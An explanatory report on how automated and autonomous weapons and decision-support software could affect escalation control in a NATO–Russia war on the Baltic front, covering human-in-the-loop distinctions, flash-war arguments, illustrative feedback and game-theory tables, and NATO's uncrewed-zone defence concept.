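# Automated and autonomous decision-making in a NATO–Russia war, and its effect on escalation control

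## Background: machine decisions, escalation and the Baltic front

Automated and autonomous decision-making in war means letting software make some of the judgements that soldiers and commanders used to make, such as whether a shape on a camera feed is a tank, which target to hit first, and when to fire. NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American states, is building such software into its plans to defend its eastern border against Russia. The land concept in those plans, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI), relies on cheap drones, vehicles with few or no crew, and AI-assisted targeting, according to The Straits Times' *NATO drafts plan to defeat Russian attack with drones and AI*. Russia is drawing its own lessons from Ukraine, where both armies have used drones in huge numbers since the full-scale invasion of 2022.

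A war between NATO and Russia would set nuclear-armed states against each other, so much would depend on escalation control, the ability of leaders to keep a war's means, area and aims within limits they have chosen. People disagree about whether leaders could keep that ability once machines do much of the sensing, choosing and shooting, partly because they use the same words to mean different machines.

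### Advice, fixed responses and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that sorts data, proposes targets or ranks courses of action, and leaves the decision to a person. It does not fire weapons, but it can still do harm, because a tired officer who receives hundreds of proposals in a shift may start approving them without reading them.

An automated response is much simpler, because the machine does one thing whenever one condition holds. It does not require AI. For example, an anti-tank mine explodes under enough weight, and a jammer switches on when it detects a drone's control signal. A person makes the decision in advance by setting the condition, without knowing exactly what will meet it.

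An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A typical example is a drone that circles over an area, compares what it detects with a stored description of armoured vehicles, and dives on a match. A swarm is a group of many uncrewed machines that coordinate with one another without an operator steering each one. The distinction between autonomous weapons and fixed responses is blurry. A ship's gun that automatically fires at any fast incoming object follows a fixed rule, but it also meets most definitions of an autonomous weapon.

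How capable software is has little to do with whether it controls a weapon. The circling drone may run on a cheap chip and kill people, while a far more capable large language model (an AI system trained on text, which can answer questions and give advice) may never control a weapon.

### One vehicle through the kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. In a hypothetical example, an armoured vehicle crosses from Russia into south-eastern Estonia before dawn. All the figures that follow are invented.

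A ground sensor detects vibration and a camera turns towards the source. Software compares the picture with stored images and labels the object an armoured personnel carrier, with a score of 87 per cent. Few people would object to these steps happening without human involvement. But the score measures only how well the picture fits the label, and does not show whether the vehicle is leading an invasion or its crew is lost or deserting.

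A drone then follows the vehicle while a decision-support system looks for a weapon within range and proposes a strike. The next step can go in quite different ways:

- With a person **in the loop**, an officer must approve the attack. She looks at the video, checks that no Estonian patrol is nearby, perhaps rings the border guard, and says yes or no.
- With a person **on the loop**, the system attacks unless somebody stops it. The officer sees a thirty-second countdown and a button. If she is busy with another screen, the strike goes ahead.
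- With the person **absent**, a soldier released a circling munition an hour ago with orders to attack armoured vehicles inside a box on the map. The munition finds the vehicle and dives, and the officer learns of it afterwards.

Somebody then has to assess the result of the strike. If software mistakes a burning wreck for a working vehicle, it will propose a second strike while people are in the target area to help the crew.

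Even in the last case, people made the decisions, but they made them earlier, when they wrote the target description and set the area and hours of operation. They had not seen this vehicle. The labels can also overstate human control. An officer who has five seconds to respond and no information except what the software provides is formally in the loop, but it's hard to see what she adds to the decision.

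An incident on 20 November 2026 illustrates a benefit and a drawback of keeping a person in the loop. Russian missiles were heading into Poland during an attack on western Ukraine. A Swedish Gripen fighter pilot had NATO's permission to shoot one down but held fire because bad weather kept him from confirming the target by eye or by camera. This account comes from *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026) in The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet relaying the Kyiv Post, so the details deserve some caution. The missiles came down in Poland and injured nobody. A machine with authority to fire on a radar track alone might have stopped one of them, but on another occasion it might have shot down the wrong target.

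### What escalation is, and what controlling it takes

Escalation can go in three directions. The violence can grow, as when an army that has used artillery starts firing cruise missiles at cities. The area can widen, say from an Estonian county to the whole Baltic Sea. Or the aims can grow, from throwing back an incursion to bringing down a government. Leaders can limit one of these while expanding another. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top military commander as Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), wants to limit the aim by stopping short of destroying the enemy completely, but his plan would immediately widen the area with missile strikes on Russian territory and Belarus.

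Escalation also differs by how it comes about:

- **Deliberate** escalation is chosen. Russia is losing a battle near the Estonian town of Narva and fires missiles at Polish ports, to frighten the allies into holding back their troops.
- **Inadvertent** escalation follows from an intended act whose effect on the enemy was misjudged. NATO navies stop a few Russian cargo ships to search for saboteurs. Moscow takes this for the start of a blockade, and its warships open fire.
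- **Accidental** escalation follows from an act nobody intended. An armed drone loses satellite navigation under jamming, drifts over the border and hits a block of flats, and the other side retaliates.

The drone is the most plausible of these. Ukrainian drones have often strayed into NATO airspace, which Kyiv blames on Russian jamming (The Straits Times, *Moscow accuses Estonia of hostile actions on ‘verge of triggering open war’*, 2026).

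The side under attack cannot tell whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. After the missiles fell in November, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that they were probably an intentional provocation, which the Kremlin denied. A deliberate test of NATO's resolve and a guidance fault leave much the same crater. Governments therefore respond to their best guess about intent, and a wrong guess can lead them to go to war deliberately in response to an accident.

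To control escalation, leaders need to know what their own forces are doing. That is harder when machines fly out of radio contact and headquarters has only their last reported position. Knowing what the enemy's weapons did also helps, but finding out can take time. Early reports of the November incident listed two missiles and a drone. By 1 December, Polish prosecutors were describing three Kh-101 cruise missiles, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). Investigators needed that time even though they were working in peacetime and the wreckage was in Polish fields.

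Leaders also need to be able to stop their forces. For machines already launched, this means recall, which is an order to return, abort or disarm. Recall requires a working communications link, a machine built to accept the order, and someone with the authority to give it in time.

The enemy also has to recognize restraint. If NATO halts its drones at the border and Russian commanders notice only that many drones are there, the restraint has achieved nothing. Northern European leaders were working on this problem in autumn 2026. UA.News' *The Baltic States Await "Open War"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reports that the Kremlin feared a NATO blockade in the Baltic Sea. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, therefore sent word through a Russian oligarch that none was planned, and then telephoned Vladimir Putin themselves. If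 this account is right, reassurance took an intermediary and personal calls from two leaders even though NATO and Russia were not fighting.

### The Baltic front

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all joined NATO in 2004, lie from north to south along the eastern shore of the Baltic Sea. Estonia and Latvia border the Russian mainland. Latvia and Lithuania border Belarus, Russia's ally, from which Russian troops entered Ukraine in the 2022 invasion. Estonia's border with Russia is about 338 kilometres long, according to Ya Libnan's *Rubio warns Ukraine war ‘metastasizing’ across Europe as Russia’s neighbors tighten borders* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Much of that border follows the Narva river and crosses Lake Peipus, which is why the invented vehicle crossed in the south-east.

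Kaliningrad is a Russian territory on the Baltic coast between Lithuania and Poland, separated from the rest of the country. Russia keeps warships and missiles there. It is the standard European example of anti-access/area-denial (A2/AD), the use of air defences and long-range missiles to keep an enemy from entering or moving within a region.

The Suwałki Gap is the strip of land along the Polish-Lithuanian border between Kaliningrad and Belarus, roughly 65 kilometres across in a straight line. Every road and railway linking the Baltic states to the rest of NATO runs through it, and Russian forces advancing from both ends could close it. Russia's overland route to Kaliningrad, in turn, crosses Lithuania. Each side could therefore cut off the other's territory with a move that it regarded as defensive. According to UA.News' *New Threats from the Kremlin*, Moscow has warned that it might respond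 to an attempt to isolate Kaliningrad with nuclear weapons.

NATO already has troops in all three Baltic states, but a large war would need many more. Steadfast Duel, a NATO exercise in October 2026, simulated about a million allied troops defending against an invader of similar size. Reinforcements could drive through the Suwałki Gap, sail to ports such as Klaipėda, Riga and Tallinn, or fly in. The sea and air routes became easier when Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, which put most of the Baltic coast in allied hands. Russian missiles can still reach the ports and airfields where reinforcements would arrive. About 80,000 American troops are usually in Europe, a number the Pentagon is reviewing. Heavy units from the United States would have to cross the Atlantic.

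NATO planners fear that Russia could mass forces before the alliance musters a strong response, then quickly seize territory, leaving NATO to accept the loss or fight to reverse it. The risk of such a fait accompli is the main military argument for having machines on the border that can start fighting at once.

### Articles 4 and 5

Two clauses of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 matter here. Under Article 4, any member can call the allies together to consult when it believes the territory, political independence or security of one of them is threatened, but the article does not oblige them to do more than consult.

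In Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, the members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each member must then assist the victim with "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. The allies have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

So no single person decides. The North Atlantic Council, in which every member has a seat, acts by unanimity, so one government can block a collective response. Each government also decides, under its own constitution, what it will contribute. SACEUR commands only the forces that governments have assigned to him. But the country under attack need not wait for anyone. Estonian soldiers or machines could fire on the vehicle in the forest under Estonia's right of self-defence well before the council met.

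NATO governments have recently become reluctant even to request consultations under Article 4. Poland and Estonia both requested them in September 2025 after reporting Russian violations of their airspace. After the missiles of November 2026, Poland settled for an emergency meeting instead, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Польша не задействовала статью 4 Устава НАТО после прилета ракет и дрона* (2026). Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4* cites diplomats who told Reuters that one reason for the general reluctance is that some European governments are unsure how much support Washington would offer. Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026), citing the outlet of that name, reports that the NATO secretary general's office worried that frequent use would make the article meaningless and asked members to hold back. Both accounts rest on unnamed officials,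 and both may be true. Under either account, the absence of an Article 4 request is weak evidence that tensions are low.

### NATO and Russia in autumn 2026

In early December 2026 NATO and Russia are not at war. NATO accuses Russia of hybrid attacks (sabotage, arson, cyberattacks and similar acts short of open war), which Moscow denies. In September Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that Russian intelligence was behind an arson attack on Milrem Robotics, an Estonian maker of military ground robots. By October NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, saw no indication that Russia was preparing a conventional attack, but he told Europeans to expect hybrid attacks to continue. Danish intelligence thought a "limited" attack possible within months, while Rice (2026) argued that *Putin is escalating against NATO but a Baltic incursion remains unlikely*. On 12 October Grynkewich set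 out his plan in Warsaw.

The incidents grew worse in November. On the night of the 14th, someone tried to burn down another Estonian firm, the drone maker Threod Systems. Estonia blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said it would close its five road crossings with Russia for at least six months. The missile incident in Poland followed on the 20th, about 35 kilometres from where European troops were rehearsing a possible post-war mission to Ukraine. Two days later, drones in the Gulf of Finland struck the *Sparta II*, a cargo ship linked to the Russian defence ministry's logistics. Ukraine's president confirmed that his country was responsible. Vesti.bg's *Русия заплаши Естония с "открита война"* reported that Finnish, Estonian and Russian vessels helped deal with the fire.

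On 23 November Russia's foreign ministry told an Estonian diplomat that Estonia's actions were "on the verge of triggering open war". It also accused Estonia of letting Ukraine attack through its airspace, which Estonia denied. The ministry reserved the right to take "political and diplomatic" measures, which are milder than the headline suggests. Russia's defence ministry has gone further, alleging a British-led plan to isolate Kaliningrad by early 2027 with drones made to look Ukrainian, according to L'AntiDiplomatico's *La Russia promette azioni "decise e appropriate" per difendere i propri interessi* (2026). The allegation rests on the ministry's word, but it suggests that the phone calls from Helsinki and Oslo did not end Moscow's fear of a blockade, or that Moscow finds the fear useful.

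The Estonian crossings closed as planned on the evening of 30 November. Latvia tightened its controls but kept its crossings open; its prime minister had called the Estonian closure a mistake unless all three Baltic states acted together. NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels on 2 December, where the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned that the war in Ukraine might "metastasize" into other countries. The ministers disagreed over whether to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, had argued in November that a missile approaching Polish airspace is already a direct threat, so destroying it over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would be self-defence. In Brussels he was more cautious and wanted the practicalities examined. His German colleague, Johann Wadephul, said that NATO should defend only allied territory, and some allies regard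 the idea as dangerously escalatory, as Business Standard's *Rubio warns of Russia-Ukraine war spillover with 'unimaginable' dangers* reported. Rutte had conceded the day before the meeting that there was no consensus.

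## The case that machine-speed fighting would escape human control

The ministers in Brussels could postpone their argument about shooting down missiles because nobody needed an answer within a minute. Some soldiers and scholars think fighting between highly automated forces would leave no time for such a delay. They fear the first exchanges could change the course of a war before any political leader understood them.

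### Hyperwar and flash war

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They use "hyperwar" to mean conflict so automated that people make few of the decisions. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's vignettes, in which swarms of uncrewed weapons on land, at sea and in the air find weak points and strike them without waiting for a human decision. In another text Husain and Allen expect machines to take over most of the decisions traditionally required to wage war. Officers often picture decision-making as a loop (observe, orient, decide, act). *AI Will Change War* (2021), which announces a talk by the two men, predicts that automation could collapse this loop.

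According to NSI's summary of the talk, Allen wanted American leaders to make moving quickly through the loop a critical part of their strategy, so he did not treat this purely as a danger. Husain's company sold AI. Their prediction is therefore partly a recommendation, and one can accept it and still believe that hyperwar would be controllable.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He warns of a flash war, in which opposing automated systems could react to each other and rapidly escalate the fighting before people can intervene. The most careful academic version of the argument is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Altmann and the political scientist Sauer.

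### How an exchange could run away

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which the two sides' swarms are close to each other. A swarm that waits for an officer's approval may be destroyed first, so its software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or hitting back. But those signs may be false. The software might mistake sunlight glinting off metal for a rocket flame, or the enemy's drones might turn suddenly for some harmless reason. If one side fires, the other side's software detects a real attack and returns fire, which seems to confirm the first side's false alarm. The exchange could then continue even if every machine was working as its programmers intended.

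On the Baltic front, humans could lose control in the uncrewed zone, the border belt where NATO wants machines to do most of the early fighting. Soldiers on a tense border often have vague orders. An officer can tell them to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to judge what that means in the situation they face. Scharre gives this example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded after Russian drones had flown into NATO airspace. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences as soldiers do, though he allows that they might.

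Neither side can test its machines against the other's beforehand. It can build an imitation of the enemy's swarm, but it is unlikely to have the enemy's software. Even a system with no opponent can surprise its makers. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's 2016 paper for CNAS, describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had missed the problem even though the line's location was known.

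Machine learning makes machine-speed fighting harder to control. Aegis and Patriot, the older American air defence systems, follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace the cause of a failure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts them with trained software, whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict in conditions unlike its training data. In war, an enemy trying to confuse the software is likely to create such conditions.

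A flaw in one drone's software is also probably present in every drone of that type, whereas if one gunner panics, those beside him may not. Scharre therefore argues in his CNAS report that militaries should estimate the damage that all weapons of one type could do together before anyone corrected them. The damage depends on how much ammunition the weapons carry, how far they can travel, how fast they attack, and how long a person takes to notice and intervene. An enemy who discovers the flaw could trigger it too.

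Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, one failure sets off the next before the operators can step in. Perrow concluded that such systems will eventually have accidents, however careful their operators are. Other researchers disagree. *Machine Failing* (2024) sets out their argument that some organisations run hazardous technology safely for years by deferring to experts and learning from failures. The US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines are the usual examples.

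That is a good answer for one navy's own equipment, but a much weaker one when two hostile systems interact. As Scharre points out, everyone who works at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, while an army's opponent is trying to make the army's systems fail.

During the Cold War, both Washington and Moscow received false warnings of nuclear attack, including one caused by sunlight on clouds and another by a training tape that somebody had loaded by accident. They avoided disaster because they had time to check the warnings. Ballistic missiles take ten to thirty minutes to arrive, and bombers take hours. Altmann and Sauer think that militaries pursuing speed would give up this time.

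### A feedback calculation

In a simple model, an exchange of fire keeps growing if each engagement provokes, on average, more than one other. The table compares two cases that begin when one drone fires on another by mistake. In the first, each engagement provokes an average of 1.5 more ten seconds later. In the second, it provokes only 0.8 more. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Time since the first engagement | Engagements in the latest round, at 1.5 | Engagements in the latest round, at 0.8 |
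|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 60 seconds | about 11 | about 0.3 |
| 2 minutes | about 130 | less than 0.1 |
| 5 minutes | about 190,000 | about 0.001 |

If each engagement triggers an average of 1.5 more, almost 400 will have taken place by the time an officer has spent two minutes looking at the video, ringing a neighbouring unit and ordering a halt. The five-minute figure comes from multiplying 1.5 by itself thirty times. It is not a forecast, because the two sides would run out of machines within range long before then. If each engagement triggers an average of only 0.8 more, the exchange dies out after about five engagements in all, even if the machines react ten times faster.

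The multiplier determines whether an exchange grows, while speed determines how far it goes before a person can act. The dispute over flash war is largely about the size of the multiplier, which nobody has measured for NATO's and Russia's systems. It will be low if machines fire only at things that have fired on them. It will be higher if they share a common alarm, so that one reported attack releases every weapon in the sector. It can also change during the fighting.

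The multiplier is known in one harmless real case, in which two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million in April 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules from the prices. One program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the rival set its own at 1.27 times the first seller's. Neither rule looks dangerous alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round.

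If the first seller had undercut its rival by 25 per cent, the product of the two sellers' multipliers would have been about 0.95, and the price would have gradually fallen without any agreement between them. One side in a war could likewise reduce the intensity of an exchange by answering fewer attacks than it receives, provided it could bear the losses.

The model's main weakness is that it treats all engagements alike. Hundreds of drones could destroy each other over an Estonian forest without changing either government's aims, whereas one drone that hits a headquarters might change them at once.

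### The flash crash of 2010

Writers on flash war nearly always cite the stock market, where programs already react to each other faster than people can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the two federal market regulators traced the start to an investment fund that was selling about $4.1 billion worth of futures, contracts whose value follows the market as a whole. The fund's program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

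An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures began to recover, although some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of those trades. Regulators introduced "circuit breakers" for single stocks, which halt trading when a price moves too sharply. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants militaries to build similar safeguards into their AI systems.

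The crash is good evidence that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, which is one part of the argument. But it is a poor guide to war because the two differ in several ways, some of which would make loss of control more likely in war and others less likely.

The most serious difference is that no one has authority over both NATO and Russia, as an exchange has over its traders. Altmann and Sauer stress that battlefields lack the market's fail-safes, and Scharre made the same point in a *Foreign Policy* article excerpted by CNAS (2018). A trading halt also affects all traders roughly equally, whereas a pause in a battle helps whichever side needs time to bring up ammunition. Some trades can be cancelled the next day, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

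In other respects the market is more dangerous. A sell order costs almost nothing and arrives in a fraction of a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and be replaced after it explodes. Prices also connect all traders automatically, whereas two drone units fighting near Narva have no connection to a Russian missile brigade in Kaliningrad unless somebody builds one or a commander gives the order.

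A state could still install a circuit breaker on its own forces. This would work only if the state could recall machines already in the air and its commanders were willing to stop while the enemy might keep fighting.

### Why militaries might delegate anyway

Armies might delegate decisions to machines despite the risks, in order to keep up with a rival that does. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not give machines authority to kill, and would delegate only where events moved too fast for people to react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

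The table below shows the problem as a game in which NATO and Russia each choose whether to keep people in control of attacks or delegate them to machines. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to NATO, and the second is its value to Russia. Higher numbers are better. These numbers are also invented.

| | Russia keeps people in control | Russia delegates |
|---|---|---|
| NATO keeps people in control | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
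| NATO delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Russia keeps people in control, NATO gets a payoff of 4 by delegating decisions to machines and 3 by keeping people in control. If Russia delegates, NATO gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping people in control. Delegating is better for NATO in both cases, and Russia faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides delegate and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they kept people in control.

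The result depends on the reward of 4 for being the only side to delegate. If autonomous weapons often hit their owner's troops or start fights their owner did not want, delegating alone might be worth only 2.5.

| | Russia keeps people in control | Russia delegates |
|---|---|---|
| NATO keeps people in control | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| NATO delegates | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now NATO does best to hold back if Russia holds back (3 against 2.5), and to delegate if Russia delegates. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual delegation, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. With these numbers, NATO should hold back only if it thinks Russia is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

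That much confidence would be hard to get. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount that inspectors under a Cold War treaty could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They know of no comparable measurement for AI. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only by a software setting, which the owner could change back minutes after the inspectors left. Altmann and Sauer suggest tamper-proof recorders that would let investigators check later whether a person had ordered an attack. These could help settle an accusation after a war, but they would give little reassurance during a crisis. The great powers also show little interest in making treaties. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February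 2026.

Scharre thinks competitive pressure to automate is weaker for nuclear weapons. He told 80,000 Hours that a government that considers automated nuclear launch unwise has no reason to copy a rival that adopts it, just as the United States gave up biological weapons even though others may have kept secret programmes. For autonomous weapons, however, he expects strong competitive pressure to remove people from at least some decisions.

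Speed can also affect decisions that people still make. In 2019 the political scientist Michael Horowitz examined the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over them. A government that expects to lose a fast war within hours has a reason to strike first. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms would be cheap and hard to defend against, and would put no pilots at risk, all of which favours the attacker. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, warns that a state may feel pressed to use its nuclear forces early if conventional AI-enabled weapons seem able to find or disable them. This escalation would be deliberate, and it could happen even if every machine worked perfectly.

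### How fast, and how soon

In a recent statement of this view, Scharre puts something like hyperwar thirty or forty years away, mainly because armies are slow to change how they fight. He expects more drones with gradually increasing autonomy in the next five to ten years, and small-scale swarms perhaps in fifteen to twenty. He expects people to cede control much sooner in cyberspace, where nothing has to travel physically. He also admits that AI keeps advancing faster than he expects, so his dates may be too late.

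He estimates that machines will be running the fighting on a large scale in thirty or forty years. A flash war needs much less automation than that. Two automated forces facing each other across one stretch of border might be enough. Altmann and Sauer exempt wars in which only one side has autonomous weapons, but that offers little reassurance here because NATO and Russia are both working on them.

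Physical limits do more to preserve human control. Scharre estimates that an exchange of missiles would still take several hours and a ground invasion at least several days, because AI does not make aircraft or missiles much faster. He also concedes that there is no real historical example of an accidental war. The claim that a war could be over before a president wakes up therefore looks weak, at least outside cyberspace.

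A weaker version of the argument still holds. Leaders might have hours to decide, but the first few minutes would already have killed soldiers and angered the public. Scharre recalls the slogan "Remember the Maine", after the American warship that blew up in Havana harbour in 1898. The cause was uncertain, but the outcry helped push the United States into war with Spain. Automated weapons could kill people in a similarly unclear incident, and leaders on both sides would then have to decide whether they could let it pass.

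## The case that autonomous defences would contain a war

NATO's planners worry more about Russia winning a small war before the alliance can respond than about machines starting a war by accident. They think uncrewed defences could stop an invasion near the border, which would make the war easier to keep limited.

### The problem the planners want to solve

Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, a planner at US Army Europe and Africa, led the development of EFDI. In Octavian Manea's *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (July 2026), he says he thinks Russia would prefer to fight NATO by attempting a fait accompli, then using nuclear threats to freeze the result. He sees the same design in Georgia in 2008, Crimea in 2014 and the first phase of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He regards the long war of attrition that followed as Russia's fallback.

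Rosenberg calls the military difficulty a "mass-and-momentum" problem. In 2022 Russia assembled roughly 150,000 to 190,000 soldiers on Ukraine's borders under the guise of exercises, and NATO would need much longer to gather a comparable force. The alliance has few troops near the border, and three Russian A2/AD complexes would obstruct their reinforcement. He expects that Russia could pose this problem within about two years of the fighting in Ukraine ending. Western officials had counted on having those years to prepare, but Mint says the alliance is now racing to strengthen its defences while Russia takes greater risks. German officials say one of these was sending a drone loaded with explosives to Leipzig airport.

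### Why stopping an attack early might limit a war

Rosenberg says that before 2022 NATO relied mainly on deterrence by punishment, which means threatening an attacker with severe retaliation. EFDI is an example of deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that it cannot take the ground. The planners' main argument for denial is that retaking land is far harder than holding it. Denial could also help limit escalation.

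Suppose Russia seized an Estonian county in three days. To take it back, NATO would have to assemble an army and attack. The build-up could take weeks, giving Moscow time to lay mines and declare the county Russian. When Russia declared four Ukrainian regions annexed in September 2022, Putin promised to defend Russian territory with every means available. Moscow could describe a NATO counter-offensive inside Estonia as an invasion of Russia. NATO's leaders would have to take the most dangerous step of the war themselves, under an explicit nuclear threat.

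If NATO stopped the Russian column near the border instead, Russia would have no county to annex, and its leaders would have to decide whether to enlarge a failing attack. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that in a confrontation between nuclear powers, it helps to leave the next dangerous move to the other side.

Uncrewed defences might also give politicians more time. Drones that held up an invasion for two days would give the North Atlantic Council two days to meet, whereas the hyperwar argument is that fast machines leave leaders less time. The Council would benefit from the delay only if the drones were attacking an actual invasion.

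In a Defense News interview carried by C4ISRNET, Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's land command said that only uncrewed systems would operate in the border zone before either side started taking casualties. That may be true for NATO, but many of the crews in an invading column's vehicles would die. Fewer allied deaths would reduce the pressure on NATO governments to retaliate, but not the pressure on the Kremlin.

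Rosenberg compares EFDI with AirLand Battle, the US Army doctrine of the 1980s for striking Soviet reinforcements before they reached the front. NATO adopted a similar concept, Follow-on Forces Attack, in 1984. Adevărul's *Teoria Victoriei lansată de NATO și două întrebări fără răspuns*, a Romanian opinion piece, notes that the political purpose was to let NATO destroy those reinforcements without resorting early to tactical nuclear weapons. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because in the 1980s NATO feared losing the conventional battle, and better conventional weapons reduced its own need for nuclear ones. If EFDI worked, Russia would be losing the conventional battle and could see a greater need for nuclear weapons.

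### How EFDI would work

EFDI began in April 2025 with a wargame in which American officers simulated a Russian invasion. The planners first developed a way to take down A2/AD complexes using constant surveillance and large numbers of cheap weapons. Around May, General Chris Donahue, who commanded both the US Army in Europe and NATO's land command, told them to combine this with a defence in depth by uncrewed systems. He first discussed the concept publicly in July 2025, at a conference in Germany. A year later he no longer held his post, which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had downgraded.

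Rosenberg divides the uncrewed zone into three layers:

- **Detection.** Cameras, infrared and acoustic sensors on the ground, together with drones that can stay in the air for a long time, find Russian forces and track them.
- **Disruption.** Cheap weapons such as one-way attack drones and bomber drones hit those forces, slow them down and break up their formations.
- **Destruction.** Rockets, artillery and cheaper long-range weapons, some of them fired from shipping containers, destroy what remains.

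Officials have not decided how wide the zone should be, and Gent says the width would vary with the terrain. Armies have tested parts of the concept in exercises.

Older kinds of defence would make the drones more effective. In January 2024 the three Baltic states agreed to build the Baltic Defence Line, which consists of bunkers, anti-tank ditches and other obstacles along their borders with Russia and Belarus, and they are also installing sensors there. Poland announced a similar programme, East Shield, in May 2024, with a budget of 10 billion zlotys (about €2.3 billion), and is now building bunkers and deploying defences against drones. A ditch holds up vehicles while drones attack them, and it leaves fewer routes for sensors to watch. It also helps with escalation control, because it cannot cross a border or misidentify a civilian as an invader. Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy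 commander of the Estonian Division, argues that obstacles can help compensate for Russia's larger numbers, and recalls how hard Soviet troops found it to dislodge German forces from the region's forests in 1944. Howard (2026), in *Strengthening Deterrence Against Russia’s Conventional Attack of Latvia, Lithuania, and Estonia*, includes reinforcing the Baltic Defence Line among six steps towards denial.

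A "data backbone" would connect the layers. Each country would keep its data in its own cloud but share what the others needed to shoot. A Lithuanian battery might, for example, fire on a column that a Latvian sensor had detected. Gent wants sensors to be able to trigger weapons across national borders, but says allies differ in how far they permit autonomous sensors to do so. If Latvia allowed automatic fire and Lithuania required an officer's approval, somebody would have to settle whose rule applied. Rosenberg also considers the authority given to autonomous systems an unsolved problem, though a solvable one. Calling a drone "uncrewed" therefore doesn't establish how much it decides, since a pilot in a bunker might steer it all the way to the target.

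NATO would suppress A2/AD further from the border. Sensors would locate air defences and missile launchers, and NATO would send enough cheap drones to saturate the defences, along with a smaller number of expensive missiles. Reinforcements could then move more freely.

Crewed forces would do most of their fighting later. Rosenberg wants to save soldiers for taking ground and manoeuvring, which uncrewed ground vehicles still do poorly. He says EFDI's true deterrent value lies in the ability to manoeuvre and threaten something Russia values, and he rejects the idea that it is purely defensive. Such a threat goes beyond denial, and Murray accordingly speaks of deterrence "by punishment and denial".

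### A force-ratio example

The uncrewed zone is supposed to reduce Russia's numerical advantage until NATO's crewed forces can fight on better terms. A simple model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War illustrates this. In it, a force's strength equals the effectiveness of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, because a larger force fires more and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

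In an invented example, 24 Russian battalions attack six NATO battalions, and trenches and obstacles make each NATO battalion four times as effective as a Russian one. NATO's strength is 4 × 6², or 144, while Russia's is 24², or 576. The two would be equal if Russia had only 12 battalions. The table shows what would happen in this example if drones destroyed some of the attackers before they reached NATO's troops and both sides then fought to the end.

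| Russian battalions destroyed in the zone | Russian battalions left to attack | Ratio to NATO's six | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 4 to 1 | Russia wins with about 21 left |
| 8 | 16 | 2.7 to 1 | Russia wins with about 11 left |
| 12 | 12 | 2 to 1 | The two sides destroy each other |
| 15 | 9 | 1.5 to 1 | NATO wins with about 4 left |

If the zone destroys a third of the attackers, Russia still wins, but with heavier losses. NATO wins only if the zone destroys more than half.

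Delaying the attack can help as much as destroying Russian battalions. If the zone held up the attack until three more NATO battalions arrived, NATO's strength would rise to 4 × 9², or 324, enough to match 18 Russian battalions. Drones would then have to destroy only a little over six. But Russia could bring up reinforcements too, and six fresh battalions would make up for those losses. The planners therefore want to hit Russian missiles and reinforcements far behind the border, even though doing so would widen the war.

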